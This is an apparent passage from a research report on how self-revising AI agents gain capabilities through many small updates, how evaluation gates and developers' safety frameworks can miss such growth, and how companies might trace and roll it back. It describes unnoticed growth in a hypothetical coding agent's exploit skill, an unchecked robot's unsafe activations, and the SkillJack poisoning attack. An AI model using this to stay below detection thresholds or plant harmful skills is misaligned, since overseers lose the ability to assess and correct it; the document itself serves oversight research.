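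No promotion added more than four tasks, or 3.9 percentage points, but together they added 12 tasks, or 11.8 points. These measured scores would meet the definition of capability accretion under the hypothetical company's flag level of five points and limit of ten. The researchers wanted this growth, but it follows the same pattern as growth that a developer might want to prevent.

Repeated tests of the same agent varied by about two tasks. If that is the standard error of one score, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.8 tasks. The largest gain from a single promotion is then 1.4 standard errors, and the total gain is 4.2. The task-by-task results also provide only weak evidence of improvement from a single revision. The second trained model newly solved 14 tasks and newly failed nine. If it had been no better than its predecessor, a split at least that favourable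 would have occurred about 20% of the time.

The total is probably somewhat too high, because at each promotion the gate was more likely to pass candidates with lucky scores. The ledger lists 17 harness candidates, across eight chains, that had already won a search on other tasks. Only nine of them improved the result on the 102 promotion tasks, and the average change was a gain of 0.18 tasks. Most of the recorded growth in the harness therefore came from selecting among proposals that, on average, made hardly any difference.

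*CoTrace* also evolved a smaller agent's harness without the gate, accepting changes without promotion tests. The agent's success rate on the search tasks fell from 26.7% to zero in five rounds, while a chain with the gate stayed between 23% and 29%.

None of the harnesses that passed the gate added a tool, so a list of tools would have shown little about any of these gains. More than half of their additions were control code that stopped the agent from repeating itself, and most of the others managed its step budget or checked its work.

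Other chains grew less evenly. With supervised training, in which the model learns from successful examples, the larger agent's score rose from 78 to 82, 86 and then 88. Between the last two promotions, the gate rejected six candidates in a row. With reinforcement learning, the smaller Qwen3.5-4B agent's score rose from 67 to 74 and then 79. The first of those promotions added 6.9 percentage points and would have triggered the five-point flag.

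### Growth on unseen tasks

Gains on the tasks that guided selection may not carry over to other work. Zhang and colleagues checked this in several ways, including a second run on Polyglot, a benchmark with programming tasks in several languages. On the 50 tasks used during that run, the best agent scored 38.0%, up from 14.0% for the original. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain almost a third smaller.

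Each run's best agent was also tested on the other benchmark. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent developed on Polyglot. The benefit was much smaller in the other direction, where the SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% to 24.5%.

Changing the language model produced a more surprising result. The table shows the share of SWE-bench tasks solved with the original and revised harnesses.

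| Language model | Original harness | Revised harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used during development | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowers the score by one point in the original harness but raises it by 9.5 points in the revised harness. A developer who approved the new model based on tests in the original harness would underestimate what it could do in the revised one.

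The growth in *CoTrace* depended more on its own harness. The large gains on the 102 promotion tasks almost disappeared on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the original harness. The untrained model solved an average of 18.7 of the 89 tasks there, the supervised model solved 18.3, and the reinforcement-trained model solved about one more than the untrained model.

The next table shows results for 300 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite. The same models ran once in a simple harness from another developer and once in the harness their own chain had produced.

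| Model | Other developer's harness | Its own chain's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.7% | 37.3% |
| Supervised training | 24.7% | 35.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 41.0% |

In the unfamiliar harness, the supervised model's repair rate was ten percentage points lower than the untrained model's, although its own record showed growth of almost ten points. It often ended without producing a repair. An auditor who used only a standard harness could therefore have reported a loss when the agent in use had become more capable.

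When each agent used its own harness, the reinforcement-trained agent scored 3.7 points higher than the agent with the untrained model. It solved 31 repairs that the other agent failed, and failed 20 that the other agent solved. A difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 16% of the time, so this is weak evidence of growth on unseen software repairs.

Chen and colleagues compared their original and improved products on 500 questions, 100 of them about topics trending at the time. A language model judged the answers' factual correctness, and the score rose from 75.8 to 86.3. But the improved product also had a newly trained database model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the growth from 30 harness versions. Its answers were about two and a half times as long, which could explain some of the rise if the judge tended to prefer longer answers.

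### When the agent changes its own method

A record can also show how an agent changes its way of working. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches for better computer programs and revises its method as it goes. The agent can change how it chooses promising programs, what it remembers, which diagnostic tools it uses and how it divides work among other agents. It can also revise the procedures it uses to decide on later changes.

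The agent chooses how many attempts to make before its next review, and its method stays fixed until then. It can then keep that method, change it or undo an earlier change. The record includes every candidate program with its score and parents, and a history of the changes to the agent. The official scoring program and the total number of attempts remain fixed.

The agent sometimes corrected or reversed its own revisions, so counting them all would overstate its development. An inventory has to show which changes are still active at each point.

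Its scores also measure something different from those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. They rate the programs the agent finds, and the final result is the best program found. The best score can't fall, even if a revision makes the agent worse at searching. Later versions also inherit all the good programs earlier versions found, which gives them a better starting point.

Suppose the best program scores 60 after 50 attempts, the agent is then revised, and the best program scores 70 after 50 more. The original agent might also have reached 70 if it had continued. To find out whether the revision helped, the researchers would have to restart both versions from the same collection of programs, give each the same number of attempts and repeat the comparison.

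Ahmed and colleagues tested the system on 21 tasks. On ten programming-contest problems, its average held-out result was 20.5% better than that of EvoX, another search system. This comparison is evidence that the whole approach works well, but it doesn't measure how much the agent's ability grew from one revision to the next.

### Losing an old ability while gaining a new one

An agent can get worse at some tasks even as a single score rises. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, use the term "capability erosion" for a decline in performance on earlier kinds of task when an agent adapts to new ones. Formally, erosion happens at a revision if the agent's average loss (a measure of error) on the earlier tasks is higher after the change than before it.

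They explain the process with an agent that is already as good as small adjustments can make it on the old tasks. If it takes one small step to improve on new tasks, its loss on the old ones increases by approximately

(η² / 2) gᵀHg,

where η is the size of the step, g is the direction of change that raises the loss on the new tasks fastest (the agent steps the opposite way), and H measures how sharply the old-task loss rises in each direction. If the new tasks depend on parts of the agent that don't matter for the old ones, the loss is close to zero.

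Because of the squared term, if an agent takes 12 equal steps in the same direction and H stays constant, the total loss is 12², or 144, times the loss from the first step. A check of the first few revisions could therefore find almost no damage, even though continued change in the same direction would do a great deal. This calculation extends the formula and isn't a result from the paper. It applies most directly to model weights, which can change by tiny amounts.

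Yu and colleagues observed a related problem in an agent for customer-service tasks. They started with a workflow built for simple tasks and revised it to handle complex ones. The revisions tended to add a check after each failure, until the workflow rejected valid but slightly unusual actions. A second version was revised the same way, but with reminders of the original workflow's aims and constraints.

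| Model that revised the workflow | Tasks | Ordinary revision | Revision with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Simple | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | Complex | 23.9% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | Simple | 46.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | Complex | 22.8% | 26.7% |

These scores compare two methods after revision and don't measure how far either agent fell from its starting point, so the 11-point difference with GPT-5.1 on simple tasks doesn't show how much performance eroded. The test also seems to have been small. The percentages for its three types of business are consistent with sets of 14, 30 and 24 simple tasks, which would make the difference eight tasks out of 68. If each agent attempted each task once, that difference could plausibly be due to chance.

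One experiment tracked the losses over time in an agent that could store only a limited number of mathematical skills. As its training moved from algebra to other topics, the agent replaced skills it had used before, and its performance on algebra kept declining over the later stages. If an auditor's anchor tasks all came from algebra, this agent would appear to be getting steadily worse, even while it was learning something new.

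The robot upgrades in *Governed Capability Evolution* show another way a useful score can hide a problem. Across six simulated rounds, the robot completed 72.9% of tasks when upgrades had no safety checks and 67.4% when they had to pass them. The unchecked robot looks better on task success alone, but the paper's abstract reports that its rate of unsafe activations was 60% by the final round.

The safety checks prevented unsafe activations. Among these checks, "shadow" tests, in which a new version runs alongside the active one before taking over, revealed 40% of the regressions, which isolated trials had missed. When an upgrade drifted after activation, returning to the earlier version worked in 79.8% of cases.

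### Steady growth, jumps and undetected growth

The records with a clear series of scores show several patterns of growth.

| Agent | Selection rule | Score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 80 iterations | Keep every agent that can still edit code | 20.0% to 50.0% | Rise with two dips in the best agent's ancestry |
| Sports Agent, 30 versions | Gain above a noise threshold on held-out questions | 78.2 to 89.0 | Rise until version 19, then almost level |
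| *CoTrace*, larger model with reinforcement learning, seven promotions | More tasks gained than lost, with some ties allowed | 78 to 90 of 102 | Small steps of up to four tasks |
| *CoTrace*, smaller model with reinforcement learning, two promotions | The same | 67 to 79 of 102 | Jumps of seven and five tasks |

Comparing later revisions with the first would reveal the growth in all four. Flagging large single steps would catch the jumps in the smaller *CoTrace* model but miss the gradual growth in the larger one. The records cover only a few agents, and each *CoTrace* chain ran once, so we can't tell from them which pattern is most common.

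None of these six studies set out to detect unwanted growth that had passed every gate. The robot study came closest, but the researchers designed the faulty upgrades themselves and chose in advance which kinds of harm to look for. Yu and colleagues looked for lost abilities. Zhang and colleagues monitored their agents' performance and code and found no evidence of harmful behaviour, but warned that repeated revision could amplify problems that the benchmark doesn't measure. Shao and colleagues found more unsafe actions in their before-and-after test of SEAgent, but that test didn't track successive revisions.

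Zhang and colleagues' work could support a more direct test, since they released their code and planned to release the full archive of changes. A researcher could give each ancestor of the best coding agent the same new exploit tasks, with the same model and budget. They selected those agents for their ability to repair software, so any rise in exploit scores would be growth in an ability they had not selected for.

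## Which revisions produced the growth, and can it be reversed?

After an alarm, the company should stop promoting new revisions of the coding agent, because each one would change the capability growth the company is trying to explain. It should also investigate a frozen copy that can't add to its own notes and skills, since the agent could otherwise keep gaining capabilities without any promotions.

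The scores that set off an alarm tend to be inflated by luck, so they are a poor measure of the growth. The company should run revisions 0 and 12 again on new exploit tasks. With 1,600 tasks for each revision, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a true rise of 12 points would be clear.

If the growth is real, the company can look for its causes in several ways. A rise in score after a revision is only weak evidence that the revision caused it, since the score can improve for other reasons, as with Organon's search for better programs. The table assumes 12 changes and 400 tasks for each version tested.

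| Method | Versions to test | Task runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search through the history | About 4 | 1,600 | Assumes that one change is responsible |
| Remove each change from revision 12 | 12 | 4,800 | Misses changes that can stand in for each other |
| Add each change to revision 0 | 12 | 4,800 | Misses changes that work only together |
| Switch four groups of changes on and off | 16 | 6,400 | Can't separate changes within a group |
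| Replace all accumulated material with the original | 1 | 400 | Doesn't identify the change |
| Test every combination | 4,096 | 1,638,400 | Cost |

### Binary search

Suppose the exploit rate jumped from 20% to 32% at promotion 8 and no other promotion changed it. The company tests revision 6 and finds about 20%, so the cause came later. Revision 9 scores about 32%, which leaves promotions 7, 8 and 9. Revision 7 scores 20% and revision 8 scores 32%, so the cause is promotion 8. With a cut-off of 26% and 400 fresh tasks per test, the chance that the search identifies the wrong promotion is at most about 2%.

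The same search fails in the original example, where each of the 12 promotions adds one point. Revision 6 now has a true rate of 26%, exactly at the cut-off, so chance decides which way the search goes. If revision 6 scores slightly high, the company searches the first six promotions, finds revisions 3, 4 and 5 below the cut-off, and concludes that promotion 6 was responsible. If it scores slightly low, the company finds revisions 9 and 7 above the cut-off and settles on promotion 7. Random error can shift the answer a little further, but the search always ends at a single promotion, which contributed only one of the 12 points.

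Comparing revisions 5 and 6 directly exposes the mistake. If promotion 6 caused the whole rise, they should differ by 12 points. Testing each revision on 1,600 tasks would easily distinguish that from a one-point difference.

### Changes that work together

Removing changes one at a time can work when there are several causes, but it assumes that each change has much the same effect whatever else is present. Suppose the whole rise comes from the search tool added at revision 3 and the notes file added at revision 9, because the agent needs the tool to find suspicious code and the notes to recognise the flaw.

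| | Without the notes | With the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the search tool | 20% | 20% |
| With the search tool | 20% | 32% |

Adding either change to revision 0 does nothing. Removing either from revision 12 lowers the rate by 12 points, so the two removals appear to explain 24 points of growth when there were only 12. The interaction is the part of the growth that separate effects can't explain:

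32 − 20 − 20 + 20 = 12 points.

Binary search would end at revision 9 and attribute all the growth to the notes. If the company had promoted the notes first, it would have ended at the search tool. Averaging over both orders credits each change with six points. That may be a fair division, but it doesn't predict what happens when the company removes one of the changes.

The opposite interaction is easier to miss. If revision 12 has two search tools and either is enough for the full 12-point gain, removing only one makes no difference, so all 12 single removals could show no effect. The company would have to remove both tools together to see the drop, and there are 66 possible pairs among the 12 changes.

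Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, found signs of a harmful interaction between skills in an agent that learns written skills from its own work. Their full system tests skills individually and then in combination. Without the combined test, the agent's collection grew from 37 skills to 58, but its success rate on 50 command-line tasks fell from 72% to 64%. Testing every subset would have required too many tests, so their system repeatedly adds whichever skill raises the joint score most and stops when none helps. This is a sensible way to build a useful collection, but it would not identify the search tool and the notes as a joint cause, because neither raises the score alone and the procedure would therefore add neither.

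Removing a change can also break the agent. If a skill from revision 10 calls the tool from revision 3, deleting the tool may cause failures unrelated to exploits, so the company should also run ordinary repair tasks on every altered version. If the success rates for repairs and exploits both fall, that suggests the removal broke the agent, but a fall in the exploit rate alone is better evidence that the change mattered for exploits.

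### Testing groups of changes

Testing the changes in groups reduces the number of combinations. The company could sort its 12 changes into four groups of three (tools, memory, prompts and control code) and test all 16 ways of including or leaving out the groups. Each group is then present in eight versions and absent from eight. With 400 tasks per version, the company can compare 3,200 results with the group to 3,200 without it, which gives a standard error of about 1.1 points. In the example of steady growth, each group adds three points, or 2.7 standard errors, which is large enough to detect, while the effect of a single change would be too small. The same tests would also reveal the interaction between the search tool and the notes, because they belong to different groups.

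Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, ran part of such an experiment. Another agent revised a coding agent's harness over ten rounds while the language model, GPT-5.4, stayed the same. The original harness had only a tool for running commands. The researchers then added each evolved component to the original harness separately, but they did not remove components from the final harness.

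| Harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Memory added | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| Tools added | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| Middleware added | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| System prompt added | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| All four added | 77.0% | 53.3% |

Middleware is control code that runs between the model and its tools, and here it forced a final check before the agent could finish. Memory, tools and middleware each raised the overall score, and their separate gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. On hard tasks, memory alone scored ten points higher than the full harness. Lin and colleagues explain that memory, middleware and the prompt all encouraged the agent to recheck its work, so with all of them in place it used up steps on repeated checks.

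The paper attributes the gain to tools, middleware and memory rather than the system prompt. The order of the components is less certain than it looks in the table, because the gain from middleware and the loss from the prompt each amount to about two tasks out of 89, and the harness had evolved on those same tasks. The prompt also contains 79 lines of rules that depend on the other components to carry them out. Testing it alone may therefore have understated its contribution, and removing it from the full harness could still have lowered the score.

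The reasons recorded for a change give limited information about its effects. In Lin and colleagues' system, the revising agent predicted which tasks its edits would fix and which they might break. It predicted 51.4% of the tasks that were later fixed, compared with 10.6% for random guesses, but only 11.1% of the tasks that the edits broke, compared with 5.4% for random guesses. Growth in exploit skill would be a side effect of work on bug repair and would probably not appear in the log.

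### Replacing everything the agent has accumulated

A company can first test whether the accumulated skills and notes matter by restoring the original ones in the current agent, keeping everything else the same, and measuring the difference.

In *EverMine*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with agents that look for formulas to predict cryptocurrency returns. As an agent works, it can save skills, tools and rules for later use. They took six long runs and copied the agent's state after it had used 25% and 75% of its budget. In each pair of copies, one kept the accumulated skills, tools and rules, and the other went back to the original set. Both kept the research history and the current portfolio of formulas, and neither could revise its set afterwards. Two repetitions of each pair gave 24 pairs in total, or 48 continuations.

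The table shows how much each portfolio then improved. The score is the average correlation between the portfolio's predictions and the returns that followed, multiplied by 1,000. The agents saw only the 2025 data.

| Data and starting point | Original set | Accumulated set | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, at 25% | 2.034 | 1.628 | −0.405 (−1.097 to 0.119) |
| 2025, at 75% | 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.042 (−0.494 to 0.573) |
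| 2026, at 25% | 3.005 | 1.749 | −1.256 (−3.107 to 0.197) |
| 2026, at 75% | 0.718 | 0.626 | −0.092 (−2.048 to 1.574) |

Every interval includes zero, and three of the four differences favour the original set. The agents had accumulated material without any clear gain in ability. A comparison of 18 complete runs, half of which allowed the agent to save new material, also found no consistent benefit.

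Still, six independent runs are too few to rule out an effect. At the 75% point on the 2025 data, the interval is wide enough that the accumulated set could have doubled the later gain or eliminated nearly all of it. Both copies could also consult the research history, so the copy with the original set might have recovered some of the same lessons from it.

Suppose the company restores the original notes and skills in revision 12 of the coding agent and the exploit rate stays at 32%. The growth may come from the model or the control code, but the agent may also be reading old repair logs that contain the same information as the removed notes. The company should repeat the test without those logs before it rules out the notes as a cause.

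### What a rollback leaves behind

Rolling back to an earlier revision is straightforward for files. Lin and colleagues store each edit separately in a version-control system, so they can undo it file by file. *MemSkill* (2026) describes an agent whose skill collection is saved after every round. If a new collection does worse than the best so far, the system restores the best one. A developer could use these saved copies to undo an unwanted gain, but would need a different trigger, since MemSkill's rule responds only to a drop in performance.

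Other effects of the later revisions can survive. Suppose the company takes the coding agent back from revision 12 to revision 8.

| Left by revisions 9 to 12 | Why it survives | What else the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| New entries in a shared notes file | Every revision reads the same file | Restore the file as it was at revision 8 |
| Skills copied to another branch | The branch has its own copies | Find and test the copies |
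| Access to a messaging service | The service stores the permission | Revoke it at the service |
| Messages already sent | The recipients have them | Contact the recipients and limit any harm |

In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) give a similar example from robotics: restoring a robot's old software doesn't repair an object the robot has damaged.

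The company should therefore test the restored agent instead of assuming that revision 8 will behave as before. If revision 8 originally had a rate of 28% and now scores 32% on a large fresh test, something from the later revisions may still be raising its score. A rollback also gives up useful work. If all 12 changes contributed equally to exploit skill, returning to 20% means losing every improvement in bug repair as well. The group tests' results on repair tasks would show whether the company could remove one group of changes and keep most of the improvement in bug repair.

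### Repairing what later revisions inherited

Deleting the original source of a problem may achieve little once an agent has learned from it. Shang and colleagues followed an agent that read its existing skills while writing new ones after each round of work. Its success rate rose to 62.3% in the third round, then fell to 50.0% by the fifth, when it had 179 skills. They tried two repairs on the final collection of skills.

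| Repair | Points recovered | Points still lost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove eight harmful skills | 1.7 | 10.6 |
| Remove those skills and their descendants | 6.7 | 5.6 |

A descendant here is a later skill that the agent wrote while the harmful skill was in its context. In one case, a skill for resolving conflicts between versions of code led to two more skills, one for merging and one for rebasing. After the researchers deleted the original, the agent still failed four of seven related test tasks.

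The experiment used only 50 tasks, with confidence intervals about 30 points wide, so the amounts are very uncertain. It also studied a loss of ability rather than an unwanted gain. A gain could persist in the same way, because a later skill can contain a useful technique as easily as a mistake.

The language model's weights never changed, so restoring a saved copy of the third-round collection should bring back roughly the third-round performance, though the agent would lose everything it learned afterwards. Shang and colleagues' claim that no later operation could restore the earlier state therefore seems too strong. Their result does suggest that repairing the damage selectively is hard, even with a complete record of descendants. Such a record is also difficult to interpret. If an agent reads its whole collection before writing each skill, every later skill counts as a possible descendant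 of every earlier one.

In their survey of safety in self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues describe the evidence on repairing descendants as "sparse". They cite SkillJack, an attack in which a poisoned record of past work leads an agent to write a harmful skill. After the original records were deleted, 80% of the attacks that worked through such skills still succeeded. They also describe SafeEvolve, a system that stopped its agents, in the reported tests, from retrieving retired skills. This shows that a system can withdraw the skills it has identified, but not that it can find everything derived from them.

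Chen and colleagues recommend quarantining suspect material and recording its descendants before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to trace the rest. The search should cover summaries, search indexes, cached plans and shared files as well as skills. Any claim of recovery should state which places the developer couldn't inspect. If the developer finds and repairs ten descendants of a skill, its repair rate is 100% even if it missed an eleventh.

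Low scores after a repair don't prove that the ability is gone, especially if the repair involved more training. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model's success rate on 408 requests fell to zero after it was trained on a new task. When the researchers supplied the identifier of the correct procedure, without its steps or the values to use, the model solved 69.85% of them. The base model, which had never learned the procedures, solved none with the same help. The identifier gave away part of the answer, so the trained model could not have reached that score unaided, but most of what it had learned was still there.

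The company should therefore test a repaired coding agent with hints, such as the name of the deleted exploit technique, as well as its usual prompts. It should test the agent again after promotions resume, because the same gate may again favour changes that happen to improve exploits. The growth could then return even if nothing survived the rollback.

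## When do developers and regulators require a new assessment after many small updates?

The hypothetical company reviews its coding agent once the exploit rate has grown by more than 10 points. AI developers and regulators also have rules for when a changed system needs a new assessment, with four main kinds of trigger. The table applies an example of each to the coding agent, assuming one promotion a month, a true gain of one point per promotion and no measurement error.

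| Trigger | Example | When slow growth sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Large change since the last full assessment | More than 10 points | Month 11 |
| Fixed interval | Every six months | Months 6 and 12 |
| Noticed jump in performance | 5 points or more in one update | Never |
| Change in the rate of progress | Five times the earlier rate for three months | Never |

A fixed interval triggers a new assessment even if nobody has noticed a change in the agent, but it only determines when the assessment happens. If the assessors test only the current agent at month 6, they learn that it solves 26% of exploit tasks but not that it started at 20%.

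### Growth since the last full assessment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied until February 2026, combined two of these triggers. Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. It required a new assessment if either of these conditions held:

- The model performed better on automated tests in risky fields by an amount equal to a fourfold increase in "effective compute".
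- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods, so tripling both increases it ninefold. If a model met neither condition, the policy required no further testing, although the official in charge of the policy could still order an assessment.

The first condition can detect slow growth because of the reference it uses. Suppose each update adds 15% to effective compute. No update comes near a fourfold increase over its predecessor, but ten updates multiply effective compute by 1.15¹⁰, or about 4.05, so the tenth meets the condition.

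After each assessment, the count starts again from the newly assessed model. In Feng and colleagues' medical-software simulations, losses built up without limit when the reference moved. The danger is smaller here because a comprehensive assessment compares the model with a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Slow growth could delay an assessment, but it couldn't change that level.

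The six-month condition covered improvements that Anthropic could not express as effective compute. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) explains that it extended the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. It had once finished its evaluations three days late and found that the extra time improved them. It also admits that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best.

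It is reasonable to accept the longer interval to avoid hurried tests. At one point a month, the coding agent would gain six points between assessments instead of three, but a hurried test could easily miss more than three points of ability.

### From a fourfold change to regular reports

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the fourfold trigger. Under the version that took effect on 8 July (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of with each new model. The report covers every publicly deployed model, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. For each model, Anthropic gives its evaluation results, safeguards and reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks.

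Anthropic's policy requires an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model analysed so far. Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of the release or finding. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

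These rules seem to measure growth from the last analysis, as the old trigger did, and an analysis in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, also counts. If Anthropic analyses the risks of every small release in its system card, the starting point for comparison moves forward each time, and perhaps no release will be significantly more capable than the one before. Every model would still have had an analysis, but nobody would have had to measure the growth across the whole series. A Risk Report must include a review of past decisions, but it doesn't have to include new tests of old models with current methods.

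For slow growth, the new schedule is about as protective as the old one, since six months was already the longest interval. The difference is larger for fast growth. If each fortnightly update adds 30% to effective compute, the total exceeds four times its starting level at the sixth update, after 12 weeks. The next regular report might not come until week 26, when the total would be about 30 times its starting level. Whether anyone publishes an analysis before then depends on what Anthropic judges to be significant.

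In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks, the documents that set out how each company will manage severe risks. For each material change, he checked whether a reader could have learned of it from the developer's own account of the revision. Zhu classifies the end of the fourfold trigger as a weakening that Anthropic only partly announced. He treats the Risk Report schedule as the trigger's replacement and notes that Anthropic announced the schedule without saying that the trigger was gone.

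That classification involved some judgement. Zhu first recorded the change as an unannounced removal, then revised this after language models repeatedly coded it differently. No other person coded the changes independently. Still, readers can check the announcement's text to confirm that it doesn't mention the fourfold trigger.

Anthropic says it made the broader rewrite because, if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Those recommendations rely on written arguments for safety, because Anthropic can't yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. This leaves room for better tests, but without the fourfold trigger, an outsider can no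 longer work out when an assessment is due by multiplying the increases from successive updates.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, made a similar change in July 2026. It had aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Zhu reports that Naver's new framework replaces this schedule with assessments before and after launch, based on how a system will be used.

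### Waiting for somebody to notice a jump

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025) calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. It calls for another if a later version of that model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, because such a change may undermine the earlier case for accepting the risks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) applies to a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold its existing safeguards don't cover. Its examples include incremental updates that turn out to be much more capable than expected.

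Both rules spare developers from repeating expensive tests after trivial changes. Whether gradual growth leads to a new assessment depends on whether staff compare the coding agent with the version they last assessed or only with last month's. Steady growth also makes an "unexpectedly" capable incremental update harder to find, because people come to expect improvement.

Zhu reports that, under a footnote in OpenAI's framework, models made by fine-tuning, distilling or compressing a model below the "High" risk threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This is sensible for a single step, but if a developer repeatedly fine-tunes the resulting models, the original finding could end up covering a much later model that nobody has tested as thoroughly. The word "ordinarily" allows exceptions, but somebody would need a reason to look for one.

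In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. They argue that developers should look for risks before signs of trouble appear, because capabilities can improve unpredictably and before safeguards are ready. Some of the possible harms could also be irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from a mistake.

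This is an argument against any rule that requires a new assessment only after someone notices a jump in capability, since the routine tests that would reveal the jump may miss it. Stelling and colleagues add that better scaffolding (the harness) can make new safeguards necessary even if the model hasn't changed. Their criticism is mainly about unpredictable growth, but it applies at least as well to growth that is predictable and too small to notice.

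A developer could reduce the work by running quick automated tests after every update and comparing the results with the last full assessment. It would then need a new full assessment only when the total difference was large or too much time had passed.

### Five times the earlier rate

Developers treat the automation of AI research differently from most other risks because they worry about how fast AI might then improve. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common threshold that outsiders could check. A model crosses it if AI progress is at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

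They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks by the method of Ho and colleagues. Let Cₙ be the score of a company's latest frontier model and tₙ its release date. The rate of improvement since the company's frontier model k releases earlier is

rₙ,ₖ = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋ₖ) / (tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ).

If r₀ is the slope of the earlier trend, the threshold is crossed when

rₙ,ₖ / r₀ ≥ 5 and tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ ≥ 3 months.

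Allowing k to be more than 1 stops a company from avoiding the rule simply by releasing a model every month.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's threshold, which is met when a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. Anterola and colleagues show that the two can be equivalent. Progress at twice the normal rate for a year produces (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 extra year of normal progress, and so does progress at five times the normal rate for three months, since (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1.

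Anterola and colleagues test the formula on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 about 134 days earlier, so scores rose at a rate of 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well below the threshold of five, and Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to reach it. The exact ratio is uncertain because they read the scores off a chart and Anthropic had calculated them using its own choice of benchmarks.

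### Why steady growth never sets it off

If a score rises at a constant rate, then C(t) = C₀ + r₀t. The gain between any two dates is r₀ times the time between them, so the measured rate is always r₀ and the ratio is always 1, regardless of the size of r₀ or the length of the series. At 16.4 points a year, a developer's models would gain 49 points in three years and 164 in ten, but the ratio would get no closer to the threshold.

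The table applies the formula to three possible histories of the coding agent, each starting at 20% and lasting two years. The baseline is the average monthly gain over the first six months.

| Monthly gain | Exploit rate after two years | Highest ratio to baseline | Threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point throughout | 44% | 1 | No |
| 3 points throughout | 92% | 1 | No |
| 0.1 points for 21 months, then 0.5 | 23.6% | 5 | Yes |

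The only agent to cross the threshold is the least capable of the three, and its gain would also be the hardest to measure. With 400 tasks per test, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.8 points, but this agent would cross the threshold by gaining only 1.5 points in three months. Even if it kept growing at its old rate, its measured gain would be at least that large about a third of the time by chance.

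The formula has to use a fixed baseline. Suppose progress doubles in speed every year, from 1 point a year to 2, 4 and 8. Each year's rate is only twice the previous year's, but the fourth year's is eight times the first year's, which crosses the fivefold threshold. Anterola and colleagues recommend a fixed period for this reason. Google DeepMind has moved away from one. Zhu notes that its threshold for automated research once described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" and now refers only to "historical rates". If those rates include last year's, the baseline already reflects some of the acceleration. Change-point detection looks for a similar change in a series, but it can also find changes much smaller than fivefold.

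None of this makes the formula wrong for its intended purpose. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare defences against each new model, whatever level the models have reached. The formula is also deliberately conservative, because the speed-up it detects happened before the newest model was available to help with research. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues use a measure of level instead. They estimate expected harm as

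number of attacks × probability of success × harm per success,

and subtract the harm expected without AI. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year and each success costs $100,000. If AI raises the success rate from 2% by 0.1 points a month, the additional harm passes $1 million a year in the eleventh month. A limit on this total would detect the steady growth that a limit on the rate would miss.

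### Anthropic's share of automated research

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, supervised by people, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress.

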